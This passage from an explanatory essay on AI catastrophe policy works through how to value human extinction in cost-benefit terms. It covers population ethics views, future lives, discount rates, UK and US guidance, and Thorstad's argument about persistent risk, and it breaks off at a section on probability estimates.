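The difference between these methods is greatest when a danger falls mainly on poor people. Suppose an AI release added 1 in 10,000 to the probability of an engineered virus that killed everyone in sub-Saharan Africa and nobody elsewhere. The release would cause about 129,000 expected deaths. The damage would be $1.3 trillion at $10 million per death, about $200 billion at the average world value, and $22 billion at income-scaled values. If only deaths in the United States were counted, the damage would be zero.

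## Deciding whether people not yet born count

Human extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent the births of everyone who might have come after them. The running case's $8.2 trillion covers only the living. Considering later generations can multiply that figure by more than a million or leave it unchanged, depending on one's position in a dispute in moral philosophy that data cannot settle.

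### Three questions about the future

Some people not yet born will exist whatever the developer decides. About 1.3 billion children will be born in the next ten years, and a catastrophe near the end of the decade would kill them too. Including them changes the total by less than a tenth, because ordinary deaths during the decade offset most of the births. Governments already count harm to such people. The social cost of carbon, for example, includes damage to people born long after the emissions.

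After an extinction, later generations never exist. Unlike the people killed, they do not die or suffer, so it is unclear whether they have lost anything.

How much people alive today would pay for humanity to continue is a separate question from whether people not yet born count. A woman might pay something to improve the odds that her great-grandchildren will live. That sum reflects her own preferences, and a survey could try to measure it.

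A standard cost-benefit analysis does not count generations that never exist. Beyond the deaths themselves, it counts only what people alive today would actually pay for humanity to continue.

### Killing 99 per cent or everyone

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit expected most people to think the greater difference was between peace and the 99 per cent war. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old.

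Counting only deaths supports the majority view that killing 99 per cent of people is a greater loss than then killing the remaining 1 per cent. At today's population and $10 million per death, a war that kills 99 per cent costs $81.2 quadrillion, and killing the last 82 million people adds only $0.8 quadrillion. But if those 82 million would have rebuilt civilisation and had 10^16 descendants (ten thousand trillion), killing them prevents more than a million times as many lives as the war destroys. The gap is much smaller if the survivors would probably have died out anyway.

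Parfit thought most people don't see extinction as uniquely bad, and a 2019 survey by Schubert, Caviola and Faber, cited by Shulman and Thornley, supports him. Only 23 per cent of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50 per cent when the researchers prompted people to consider long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. Many respondents had probably overlooked later generations rather than decided that they don't matter. But a prompt can also suggest the answer the researcher wants, and respondents didn't have to spend any money based on their answers.

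### The argument for counting potential people

The best-known argument for treating the loss of later generations as overwhelming has three premises:

1. The future could contain an enormous number of people.
2. Their lives would be good on average.
3. Other things being equal, the world is better if it contains more good lives.

*How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry 2021) first estimates the number of future people if humanity never leaves the Earth. Our species has survived for so long that its yearly risk of extinction from natural causes is probably below 1 in 87,000, and other mammal species typically last 1 to 10 million years. Newberry assumes that humanity will last a million years with 11 billion lives a century, which gives roughly 100 trillion (10^14) future lives. Bostrom's Earth-bound estimate assumes a smaller population of a billion people but a longer future of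 a billion years, which gives 10^16 lives.

The number of future people is far larger if humans settle other planets. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much power as reaches the Earth, and Newberry assumes that the population could grow in proportion. For the wider universe, *How big is the cosmic endowment* reproduces a calculation by Bostrom in which a tenth of stars have a planet that is or could become habitable, and each of these planets has a billion inhabitants for a billion years. Newberry gives Bostrom's total as at least 10^35 lives. The total is larger still if future minds run on computers instead of brains.

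The philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, use three figures to argue that effects on the far future are the most important feature of many present decisions. The table shows how many lives the running case's 1-in-10,000 risk would prevent, in expectation, on each estimate:

| Estimate | Main assumptions | Future lives | Expected lives prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
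| Newberry, Earth only | 11 billion lives a century for a million years | 10^14 | 10 billion |
| Greaves and MacAskill, restricted | similar, with no space settlement or computer minds | 10^14 | 10 billion |
| Bostrom, Earth only | a billion people for a billion years | 10^16 | 1 trillion |
| Greaves and MacAskill, low | a one-in-a-billion chance of filling the Solar System | 10^18 | 100 trillion |
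| Greaves and MacAskill, main | their minimum for a reasonable estimate | 10^24 | 10^20 |
| Newberry, all scenarios | includes other stars and computer minds | 10^30 | 10^26 |
| Bostrom, computer minds | simulated human brains throughout the reachable universe | 10^52 | 10^48 |

These are averages over possible futures, and the largest futures dominate them. A 50 per cent chance that humanity dies out soon only halves the average, but a 1 per cent chance of a trillion lives a century for 100 million years multiplies the restricted estimate by 100. Giving space settlement even a tiny chance therefore raises the total far above the 10^14 or 10^16 that results from ruling it out. Newberry calls his overall estimate less robust than his Earth-bound one. The running case below uses 10^16 because that figure doesn't assume space settlement or conscious computers, though it does assume that humanity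 survives for a billion years, which is a very long time for a species.

The second premise would also fail if the average future life contained more suffering than happiness, in which case each extra life would count against survival. Bostrom expects technology and moral progress to make later lives better than today's. Leigh's Australian Treasury lecture cites O'Brien's argument that most wild animals may experience more suffering than enjoyment, so total animal welfare on Earth may already be negative. Future humans might be able to relieve that suffering, which would be another reason to want them to exist.

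If we accept all three premises and assume 10^16 future lives, the developer's decision prevents an expected one trillion people from being born. At $10 million each, that loss is $10 quintillion, or more than 80,000 years of world output at today's level. The $8.2 trillion for people now alive is less than a millionth of that.

### What the main positions imply

Philosophers disagree mostly about the third premise. On the person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. If so, generations that never exist add nothing to the damage, which stays at $8.2 trillion.

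The standard objection to the person-affecting view is the non-identity problem. Who is born depends on who meets whom and when, so any large policy changes which people will exist later. Suppose a government buries nuclear waste carelessly and it sickens people 300 years from now. If the government had been more careful, different people would have lived. As long as the victims' lives are still worth living, the carelessness made none of them worse off, so the person-affecting view gives no grounds for condemning it. Greaves and MacAskill apply the same reasoning to climate change. Almost all the expected damage falls on people not yet born, and any policy will change which people are born, yet governments clearly ought to act.

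Defenders can reply with a "wide" version of the view, in which it does not matter who the people are. It matches each person in the smaller population with someone in the larger one and compares their welfare. The careless burial then counts as worse, as it should. Extinction still does not count as a loss for the unborn, because people who never exist have no one to be matched with, so the $8.2 trillion figure does not change.

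Valuing a missing generation at exactly zero, however, creates a consistency problem. Suppose 10^16 people flourish in one future, and the same number live a tenth less well under a permanent AI dictatorship in another. On the wide view, the dictatorship is far worse. But if a missing generation is worth zero, both futures are as good as extinction for the unborn, so they are equally good. Defenders can avoid this conclusion by saying that populations of different sizes cannot be ranked at all. The value of the missing generations is then undefined, and an analyst who enters zero for it needs some further reason.

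The dictatorship example also shows that population ethics matters less when people survive, because a large population exists either way and only its welfare is at stake. Greaves and MacAskill use such cases to argue that AI safety is important on most views.

On the total view, every good life adds to the value of the world, so the damage is $10 quintillion. Parfit showed that this view leads to what he called the repugnant conclusion. A world of two trillion people with a welfare of 1 each, whose lives are barely worth living, counts as better than a world of ten billion people with a welfare of 100 each, because its total welfare is two trillion rather than one trillion. Supporters of the view reply that people have poor intuitions about very large numbers, and that a life barely worth living is still good for the person who has it. A more direct reply in the case of extinction is that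 the choice is between many good lives and none, so a person can reject trading quality for quantity and still regard extinction as an immense loss.

Critical-level views are a compromise in which a life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds some positive level. The value of a population is calculated by subtracting that level from each person's welfare and adding up the results. If a future life has a welfare of 100 and the critical level is 50, the loss is halved to $5 quintillion. With a critical level of 100 the loss is zero, and with a higher one the absence of future generations counts as a benefit of extinction.

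Critical-level views lead to the sadistic conclusion, that adding people in agony can be better than adding a larger number of people with decent lives. With the critical level at 50, adding 1,000 people with a decent welfare of 40 lowers the value of the world by 10,000. Adding ten people in agony, at −100, lowers it by only 1,500, so creating the ten is less bad. A common reply is to replace the single level with a range, so that adding a life within the range makes the world neither better nor worse. That softens the conclusion, but it leaves the dollar figure undefined whenever future lives fall within the range.

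On averaging views, the value of an outcome depends on the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. About 100 billion people have lived so far. If their welfare averaged 40 and future lives would reach 100, extinction would keep the average near 40 when it could have approached 100. That loss is equivalent to 6 × 10^15 deaths, measured by how much a single death lowers the same average, so the figure for the running case is $6 quintillion. If future lives were no better than past ones, the loss of future generations would add nothing to the figure.

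On the average view, the value of survival depends on how happy people were in ancient Egypt, which seems odd. The sadistic conclusion applies to this view too. In a world of 10 billion people at 100, adding another 10 billion at 90 lowers the average to 95, while adding 100 million in agony lowers it only to 98. Defenders can point out that every rival view also has an unwelcome result. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved that no theory of population can satisfy every requirement on a short list of plausible ones.

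| View, with 10^16 future lives | Damage in the running case |
|---|---|
| Person-affecting | $8.2 trillion |
| Total | $10 quintillion |
| Critical level at half of future welfare | $5 quintillion |
| Critical level equal to future welfare | $8.2 trillion |
| Averaging, with past lives 40 per cent as good as future ones | $6 quintillion |

Almost no estimates fall between the trillions and the quintillions of dollars. An analyst who is unsure which view is right might weight each figure by her confidence in that view, but the total view can still dominate the result. Even if she gives it a one-in-a-million chance of being right and the person-affecting view the rest, the total view contributes $10 trillion, more than half of her estimate.

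### Pricing someone who will never exist

The $10 quintillion estimate values each missing life at $10 million, the value of a statistical life (VSL). The VSL is based on what living people would pay for small cuts in their own risk of death. Someone who never exists has no income and faces no risk, and nobody ever pays to be born. But people who are alive in 2150 will earn wages and buy safety products such as smoke detectors, so an analyst can estimate what they will pay for their own safety.

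Living people cannot pay on behalf of people not yet born either. Each would have to pay $1.2 billion, an equal share of $10 quintillion, to eliminate a 1 in 10,000 risk.

Economists who want to include future generations can add up welfare instead. They decide whose lives belong in the sum, then ask how much consumption the present generation could give up without lowering the total. This makes the ethical choice explicit, and it doesn't require willingness to pay from anyone. With Jones's utility formula and a gamma of 2, the largest share of consumption worth giving up, s, satisfies

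s ÷ (1 − s) = risk × 6 × (years of life lost in an extinction ÷ years the living have left)

The 6 is Jones's value for a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For simplicity, the figures below assume that everyone consumes as much as his average American, that the living have 40 years left, and that future people live for 80. If only the living count, removing the running case's risk is worth 0.06 per cent of each person's consumption for life. Counting one future generation of the same size triples that to 0.18 per cent. Counting 10^16 future lives raises it to 99.93 per cent, which leaves each person $27 a year.

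Nobody could live on $27 a year, so the formula is no longer meaningful at this point. The calculation still shows that willingness to pay is limited by what people have and choose to give, while a welfare sum has no such limit unless the analyst adds one. A corrective tax of $10 quintillion would be a ban in practice. It would stop a release worth $100 billion to society if the added risk were more than one in a trillion.

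### Whether full counting asks too much

Shulman and Thornley's main objection to using the argument in government is that it "overshoots". It supports more spending on safety, but it also supports extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. If 10^16 lives are at stake, the three-month delay in the running case would be worth its $5 billion cost even if it removed a risk of only 1 in 20 trillion.

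Shulman and Thornley give examples of what governments might do if they counted all future people when setting policy. Governments could pay researchers in risky fields high salaries to do something else. They could build self-sufficient underground colonies, permanently cut off from everyone else, and train the residents to restart civilisation. To pay for this, they would raise taxes on consumption and cut pensions, medical care, parks and sport. Voters would soon remove any government that tried this. Shulman and Thornley also object to calculating a cost per life-year with all future people included, as Matheny did for asteroids, and then comparing it with a threshold from ordinary health care. A government that funded everything passing that test would spend more than most citizens would accept.

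The objection is about what a democracy can adopt, so it does not show that the premises are false. Greaves and MacAskill add that even if morality limits how much anyone must sacrifice, society is nowhere near that limit, so the limit does not justify doing as little as it does now. They compare the situation to a war, in which people accept the loss of comforts they could normally insist on. Their claim also concerns the next dollar at present levels of spending, and they are unsure whether it would hold if the world already devoted 10 per cent of its output to the long-term future. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney find that the standard arguments justify some investments in the far future but leave open whether very large ones are justified.

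A related worry is that maximising expected value can favour gambles that will almost certainly fail. Greaves and MacAskill consider a choice between saving 1,000 people for certain and a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives in expectation, yet most people would save the thousand. They call the willingness to take such gambles "fanaticism" and count it among the most plausible weaknesses in their case. In defence of fanaticism, they cite Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, who imagine starting with a guaranteed modest benefit and moving through a long series of gambles. Each is slightly less likely to succeed than the one before but offers a far larger benefit, until the last offers a tiny chance of an enormous one. Anyone who prefers the guaranteed benefit to the last gamble must at some step refuse an arbitrarily large gain because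 of an arbitrarily small drop in its probability, which also seems unreasonable.

Greaves and MacAskill add that a government's chances of preventing a catastrophe are not so small. They estimate that $1 billion of well-chosen spending on AI safety would lower the probability of catastrophe by at least 1 in 100,000, and the reduction in the running case is larger, at 1 in 10,000. People wear seat belts on journeys where the risk of death is only one in a million. This comparison answers the worry about the chance of preventing an extinction, but not the one about how much survival is worth, because their low estimate of 10^18 future lives can come entirely from a one-in-a-billion chance of filling the Solar System.

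If $1 billion spent on AI safety lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000, as Greaves and MacAskill estimate, saving the lives of people now alive would cost about $12,000 each. That is three times the $4,000 they give for saving a life with mosquito nets, so a donor who wants to save the most lives would have to count future people to choose AI safety. An American official who values preventing a death at $10 million could justify the spending by counting only people now alive. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that they have no hard evidence for their estimate, but even if it is a hundred times too optimistic, each life saved would cost about $1.2 million, still well below the official's $10 million.

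Shulman and Thornley go further, arguing that spending based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce the risk almost as much as spending that fully counted people not yet born, because the cheapest and most effective measures are justified either way and later ones add less. In their example, an engineered disease has a 10 per cent chance of spreading widely and, if it does, a 10 per cent chance of ending humanity, for a total risk of 1 per cent. One programme would halve the chance of spread, and another would halve the chance that spread leads to extinction. Whichever comes first cuts the total risk by half a percentage point, and the other then cuts it by only a quarter of a point.

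This is plausible for research grants and disease monitoring, but less plausible for delaying AI. Under Bostrom's assumptions about superintelligence, counting future people lengthened the justified delay from a day and a half to about six years. If slowing AI is one of the most effective ways to make it safer, counting future people leads to very different policies than leaving them out.

### What present people would pay for the future

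Shulman and Thornley propose that governments account for future generations in their budgets by counting citizens' altruistic willingness to pay, the amount they would give to uphold their moral commitments. The proposal builds on a 2017 article by the legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein. The approach has precedents, including a US Department of Justice assessment of a rule on access to public buildings. The department considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to help those who do, and noted that a few pennies each would be enough to justify the rule.

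If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year for what Shulman and Thornley call pure longtermist goods, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on them. Their main example is a refuge where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. Refuges would save few of the people now alive, so they fail an ordinary cost-benefit test.

One objection to counting altruism is that people who care about what others gain should also care about what others pay, so the two cancel out and counting only the gains inflates the total. Shulman and Thornley reply that future generations will not pay for a refuge built today. They also argue against leaving such projects to charity, because many people will contribute only if they know that others are contributing too, which a tax can guarantee.

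The $5 is an illustration, and nobody seems to have measured the real amount. A 2022 survey that Shulman and Thornley cite found that people tend to think it good to create happy people, but it didn't measure how much they would pay for it. In the running case, $5 a year for ten years comes to $50 per American and $17 billion in all, which adds 5 per cent to the $340 billion. Richard Posner's "crude adjustment" for future lives is a doubling, which would require each American to pay as much for humanity's future as for her own survival.

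Respondents might also offer the same $50 whether the risk to be removed was 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million, as people often do when surveyed about their own safety. A regulator reviewing hundreds of AI releases could not then add $17 billion to the damage from each, because most citizens would expect to pay the $50 only once.

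## Discounting and the expected length of the future

Counting 10^16 future lives raises the running case's damage from $8.2 trillion to $10 quintillion, but only if a life in a hundred million years has the same weight as a life today. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, which governments commonly use, adding every later generation raises the $8.2 trillion by less than half. An analyst who counts future people must therefore also choose a discount rate, and if that rate is close to zero, she needs a hazard rate too.

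### Adding up all future years

Suppose the population stays at 8.2 billion for as long as humanity lasts, and every year of life is equally good. Leigh's Australian Treasury lecture adds up welfare over time and multiplies it by a survival term, which is 1 while humanity exists and 0 after extinction. Nobody knows when the change from 1 to 0 will come, so the analyst uses the probability of survival instead. With a constant hazard rate h, the chance that humanity still exists after t years is e^(−ht). Discounting at rate r gives a year of life at that time a weight of e^(−rt). Multiplying the two and adding up over all future time gives:

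weight on all future life-years = 1 ÷ (r + h)

The discounted expected length of the future is measured in years for the whole population. With no discounting and a hazard rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, it is 10,000 years, the average time that humanity would survive. With a discount rate of 3 per cent and a negligible hazard rate, it is 33.3 years.

People now alive have about 40 years left. Discounted at rate r, those years count for

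(1 − e^(−40r)) ÷ r

At 3 per cent this is 23.3 years, so everyone born later adds another 10 years, or 43 per cent. The $10 million value per death already covers the victim's own remaining years, so the last column multiplies $8.2 trillion by the ratio of the two totals:

| Discount rate | People now alive | Everyone, now and later | Increase from counting later people | Running case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
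| 7% | 13.4 years | 14.3 years | 6% | $8.7 trillion |
| 3% | 23.3 years | 33.3 years | 43% | $11.7 trillion |
| 2% | 27.5 years | 50 years | 82% | $14.9 trillion |
| 1% | 33.0 years | 100 years | 203% | $24.9 trillion |
| 0%, with a hazard rate of 1 in 10,000 | 40 years | 10,000 years | total is 250 times as large | $2.05 quadrillion |

The first four rows leave out the hazard rate, because 1 in 10,000 would change the totals by 1 per cent or less.

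The calculation assumes that everyone now alive will live exactly 40 more years and then be replaced all at once. If their numbers instead fall steadily to zero over 80 years while births fill the gap, more of the later people live early enough to carry weight after discounting. At a discount rate of 7 per cent, later people then add 22 per cent to the value counted for people now alive. They add 61 per cent at a rate of 3 per cent and 100 per cent at 2 per cent.

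Richard Posner's doubling of the loss corresponds to a discount rate of about 1.7 per cent in the simpler calculation. Bostrom's figure of 10^16 future lives requires a discount rate of zero and, at today's population, a hazard rate of about 1 in 100 million a year.

### The Ramsey rule

Economists usually build the discount rate from a formula named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher who published it in 1928:

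discount rate = impatience + gamma × growth

Impatience, or pure time preference, is the yearly rate at which welfare loses weight merely because it comes later. Growth is the yearly rise in consumption per person. If consumption grows by 2 per cent a year, people in 50 years will be 2.7 times as rich as today. An extra dollar will then do them only as much good as 37 cents would do someone today if gamma is 1, or 14 cents if gamma is 2. This second part of the formula would apply even to a government with no impatience.

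Four versions of the rule give quite different rates:

| | Impatience | Gamma | Growth | Other adjustments | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK rate from 2003 to 2026 | 0.5% | 1 | 2% | +1% | 3.5% |
| Freeman and Groom | 0.5% | 1.25 | 1.5% | −0.5% and +1%, then rounded | 3.0% |
| Nicholas Stern, 2006 | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | none | 1.4% |
| William Nordhaus, 2007 | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | none | 5.5% |

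The second row comes from *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report for the UK Treasury. Freeman and Groom subtract 0.5 points because the chance of a very deep slump makes safe savings more valuable. They add 1 point because most public projects pay off best in good times, when people need the money least. The economists Stern and Nordhaus disagreed about how urgently governments should act on climate change, mostly because they used different discount rates.

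### Discounting lives more slowly than money

Economic growth is a reason to discount money but not lives, because a year of life doesn't lose value as people get richer. For this reason, HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) drops the growth term for effects on health and life, which lowers the discount rate from 3.5 to 1.5 per cent.

Freeman and Groom prefer a different method that leads to almost the same answer. They would put a money value on each future year of life, let that value rise with income, and then discount it like any other sum. If the value of a life-year rises by 2 per cent a year and the discount rate is 3.5 per cent, the life-year loses about 1.5 per cent of its weight each year. In general:

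net rate for life-years = r − e × growth

Here e is the income elasticity of the VSL. With a discount rate of 3 per cent, growth of 1.5 per cent and an elasticity of 1, the net rate is 1.5 per cent. Counting later people then adds 122 per cent instead of 43 per cent, which brings the running case to about $18 trillion. With an elasticity of 0.4, the net rate is 2.4 per cent and counting later people adds 62 per cent.

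If e equals gamma, growth cancels out of the net discount rate and only impatience remains. This happens in Jones's utility formula with gamma at 2, where the dollar value of a life-year eventually rises twice as fast as consumption. If the value of a life-year grows at a rate equal to the discount rate, for instance 2 per cent a year, the net rate is zero and only the hazard rate keeps the total finite.

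The difference between money and lives would be even greater if AI made economies grow very fast. *The Economics of p(doom)* says growth could reach 20 to 30 per cent a year once machines can do all valuable work. At 20 per cent, with gamma at 1, a dollar ten years from now is worth about 16 cents today. An analyst who applied that rate to deaths, without raising the value of each death, would count six deaths in ten years as roughly one death now.

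Official discount rates can also contain a hidden hazard rate. The UK discounts lives at 1.5 per cent a year, of which 0.5 points reflect impatience and 1 point reflects what HM Treasury calls catastrophic risk. Freeman and Groom observe that this second term combines human extinction with individual deaths and projects becoming obsolete, without specifying how much each contributes. If the whole point represented extinction, humanity would have a 63 per cent chance of dying out within a century. An analyst who adds her own hazard rate to the official rate counts part of the same danger twice. She should remove the catastrophic-risk term first, especially when the policy under review is meant to change that danger.

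### Whether impatience is defensible

Ramsey set the rate of impatience at zero. He called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. Stern agreed, and his rate of 0.1 per cent allows only for the possibility that humanity will go extinct. The philosopher John Broome argues that a person's welfare counts equally whenever she lives, though it can still make sense to discount the goods she consumes.

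Impatience has its oddest consequences over long periods. Leigh points out that a 5 per cent discount rate makes Christopher Columbus worth more than all 8 billion people now alive. At that rate, one life 500 years ago has the weight of about 39 billion lives today. Nobody uses the rate this way, and HM Treasury tells analysts not to discount backwards at all, but the same arithmetic values one life now above 8 billion lives in 500 years. Even at 1 per cent, one life now equals 145 lives in 500 years, which is still hard to defend.

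The simplest argument for giving later events less weight is that people are impatient. In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, a discussion among health economists, Matthew Taylor notes that people look forward to weekends and put off the dentist. His colleague Hayden Holmes replies that health differs from money because nobody can save or trade it, and that many people would accept slightly worse health now to be healthier in old age. In any case, a person's preference for taking her own holiday this year rather than next doesn't show that a stranger's death matters less because it happens later.

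Nordhaus makes a better argument, that governments should choose a rate that matches the returns people earn on their savings, because money spent on a low-return project could have gone into something that left future generations richer. He also showed that very low impatience can justify large sacrifices now to prevent small losses far in the future. Suppose scientists find a flaw in the climate system that will cost 0.1 per cent of consumption every year for ever, starting in about 200 years. With Stern's parameter values, the present generation should give up 56 per cent of one year's consumption to remove it, even though the people it would help will be much richer.

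The economist Partha Dasgupta made a related objection. In a simple model with an impatience of 0.1 per cent, a gamma of 1 and a safe return of 4 per cent, society should save 97.5 per cent of its output. But raising gamma to 2 cuts the saving rate to about 49 per cent at the same impatience. So the extreme result comes from combining low impatience with a low gamma, and it doesn't show that zero impatience is wrong.

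Broome replies to the argument from markets that only living people trade in them, so market returns cannot show how much the unborn should count. The gap between the two approaches has also narrowed for safe investments. Freeman and Groom report that inflation-protected British government bonds yielded between 1.7 and 2.2 per cent in June 2026, close to the 1.875 per cent that their version of the Ramsey rule gives before any addition for project risk. Nordhaus's 5.5 per cent is closer to what investors earn on risky investments.

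The case for zero or very low impatience is stronger for life-years than for money. Nordhaus's and Dasgupta's examples are about money, and they are persuasive because they involve taking it from poorer people to give to richer ones. Losing a life-year will not matter less to future people because they are rich.

Once growth cancels out, small differences in impatience have a large effect on the damage estimate. With a hazard rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, counting later people multiplies the running case's damage by 2.2 at Nordhaus's impatience of 1.5 per cent, 5.4 at the UK's 0.5 per cent, 23 at Stern's 0.1 per cent and 250 at zero. Surveys and markets cannot measure impatience to a tenth of a percentage point. Freeman and Groom keep the UK's 0.5 per cent partly on the basis of expert opinion, and they give the plausible values as "0 or 0.5%".

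### Why uncertainty lowers the rate for the distant future

Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, showed in 1998 that an analyst who is unsure of the right rate should use a lower one for later years. Suppose 1 per cent and 7 per cent are equally likely to be right. It is tempting to use the average of 4 per cent. But what multiplies a future benefit is its weight, so she should average the weights:

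| Years ahead | Weight at 1% | Weight at 7% | Average weight | Single rate that gives this weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.508 | 0.707 | 3.5% |
| 100 | 0.370 | 0.001 | 0.185 | 1.7% |
| 500 | 0.007 | almost 0 | 0.003 | 1.1% |

After a century, the 7 per cent case contributes almost nothing to the average, so the 1 per cent case determines the result.

Christian Gollier, a French economist, found that the opposite conclusion seems just as reasonable. Over a century, $1 invested today grows to $2.70 at 1 per cent or $868 at 7 per cent. The average is $435, equivalent to a rate of 6.3 per cent. This method makes the rate rise with time. Gollier and Weitzman resolved the puzzle together in 2010. If investments really do return 7 per cent for a century, people will be so rich that each extra dollar means little to them. When the analyst allows for this, both methods give the same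 answer, and the rate declines towards its lowest possible value.

How fast the discount rate declines depends on the evidence about growth. Freeman and Groom used British consumption data from 1830 to 2025 and found that ordinary fluctuations justify hardly any decline. A stronger reason for decline is the possibility of a long era of slow growth, which many of the people they surveyed expect. This possibility lowers the rate by about 0.75 percentage points over a century, and little more after that. They warn that at very long horizons, tiny changes in the assumptions greatly change the result.

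### The rates that governments use

Under the 2003 edition of Circular A-4, US agencies should report results at discount rates of both 3 and 7 per cent. The lower rate reflects what savers earned on government bonds, and the higher one reflects the pre-tax return on private capital. For rules that affect later generations, agencies may add a test at a lower positive rate. The 2023 edition, since withdrawn, had replaced both main rates with 2 per cent.

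In Britain the government cut its headline rate from 3.5 to 3 per cent in its autumn 2026 Budget. According to the University of York (2026), ministers accepted 15 of the Freeman and Groom review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and will review the rate every five years. The table compares the February 2026 guidance with the rates that the review recommended:

| | Years 0–30 | Years 31–75 | Years 76–125 |
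|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 guidance, standard | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| February 2026 guidance, health and life | 1.5% | 1.29% | 1.07% |
| Review, standard projects | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.25% |
| Review, protection against disasters | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.75% |

The February guidance also required analysts to repeat, with impatience set to zero, any calculation that ran beyond 50 years. Freeman and Groom would drop that test because they think a present value should be a single number. They would show the undiscounted benefits year by year so that ministers can discuss fairness separately.

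Using HM Treasury's health discount rates roughly doubles the running case's total if the analyst counts future people up to year 125, when the Treasury's schedule of rates ends. The choice of rate matters much less for people alive now. Cutting it from 3 to 1.5 per cent raises the weight of a death ten years away by only 16 per cent.

The 1.5 per cent rate in the last row of the table could matter for AI. Freeman and Groom reserve it for what they call social insurance, projects such as pandemic preparedness that pay off most when society is in decline. At this rate, the conservative benefit that Shulman and Thornley calculated for their American programme would rise from $646 billion to about $1.09 trillion. The lower rate suits a programme that helps the survivors of a global catastrophe, because they would be poor and each dollar would help them more. It fits the prevention of extinction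 less well, because the people saved would go on living in an ordinary economy, or in a very rich one if the AI works as intended.

The disaster rates also produce strange results when combined with a rising value of life. If the value of life grows by 1.5 per cent a year, the net discount rate for life-years is zero for the first 30 years and negative after that, so later lives count for more than present ones. Freeman and Groom recommend abandoning standard rates beyond 125 years and analysing welfare directly, which for extinction means estimating how long humanity would otherwise last.

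### Thorstad's argument that high risk makes the future short

Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 6. Like his figure for AI, this covers more than extinction, but it is an example of a high estimate. Spread evenly over the century, it equals a hazard rate of 0.18 per cent a year. If that rate continued for ever, humanity would last about 550 more years on average. Without discounting, the running case's damage would be about $112 trillion, compared with $2.05 quadrillion at a hazard rate of 1 in 10,000 a year.

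People who argue for spending heavily to reduce extinction risk usually say both that the risk is high and that the future is enormously valuable. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that these claims conflict if the risk stays high, because humanity will probably not be around to enjoy that future.

Suppose a programme removes a tenth of this century's risk and leaves later centuries as dangerous as before. If the risk is 1 in 6 a century, the programme lowers it by 1.67 percentage points, and the future it saves lasts 550 years on average. Multiplying the two gives a gain of about nine years of life for the whole population. If the risk is 1 in 1,000, the programme lowers it by only 0.01 points, but the future it saves lasts 100,000 years on average, so the gain is ten years. The two effects cancel because a higher risk gives the programme more to prevent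 but also shortens the future it saves. Even a programme that removed all of this century's risk would gain at most a hundred years of life for everyone, which is valuable but far less than 10^16 lives.

### The reply that the danger may pass

Ord and others answer that the present danger may be temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan called it a time of perils, in which people have gained the power to destroy themselves before learning to control it. If humanity gets through, it might become much safer. The table gives the average number of years that humanity would last if Ord's 1 in 6 a century applied only for a limited period:

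| Length of the dangerous period | Later hazard rate of 1 in 10,000 a year | Later hazard rate of 1 in a million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 8,400 years | 833,000 years |
| 300 years | 6,000 years | 579,000 years |
| 1,000 years | 2,100 years | 162,000 years |
| 5,000 years | 550 years | 660 years |

If the danger ends after a century, surviving it is worth 15 to 1,500 times as much as it would be under Thorstad's assumption of constant risk. But if the danger lasts for 5,000 years, the safe period afterward hardly matters, because humanity would almost certainly not survive long enough to reach it.

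Thorstad accepts this arithmetic but doubts that the risk will fall far enough, soon enough, and then stay low. Even returning to the natural risk of extinction, which Newberry puts below 1 in 87,000 a year, would require cutting Ord's rate about 160-fold. Settling other planets might protect humanity from an asteroid, but it offers less protection from a hostile AI that could follow the settlers. New technologies may also bring new dangers.

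There are some reasons to hope that the yearly risk will fall. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, richer societies spend more on safety and the risk eventually declines. Shulman and Thornley expect humanity to be better prepared in later decades, though they also think that some of the worst dangers may arrive only then. Part of the risk from AI might also be a transition risk, which humanity would face only once. None of this shows that the risk will fall 160-fold, and we have no other civilisation to compare ours with.

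Uncertainty nevertheless strengthens the reply, for the same reason that it lowers the discount rate in Weitzman's argument. Suppose an analyst is 90 per cent sure that Ord's risk will continue for ever, but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it will fall to 1 in a million a year after a century. The average future is then about 84,000 years, and more than 99 per cent of it comes from the case she thinks unlikely. Her total would be close to Thorstad's only if she were nearly certain that the danger would not pass. But the average also depends on a small probability that she has no good way to estimate, which raises the worry about fanaticism again.

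The dispute between Thorstad and Ord over whether risk will fall matters only if the net discount rate on life-years is very close to zero. At a rate of 0.5 per cent, constant risk at Ord's level gives a total of 147 discounted years. If the risk falls to 1 in a million after a century, the total rises to 174, an increase of 18 per cent. At 3 per cent the increase is well under 1 per cent, so a US agency that uses the rates in Circular A-4 does not need to settle the dispute.

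## Choosing a probability when none can be measured

The running case assumes that the developer's decision adds 1 in 10,000 to the probability of extinction. Expected damage is proportional to this added probability. A real regulator would have to estimate it from opinions, because there are no past AI catastrophes to count. Published opinions about the risk over the next ten years differ by a factor of about a thousand, whereas the highest official value of a life is only about seven times the lowest.

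### Surveys and forecasts

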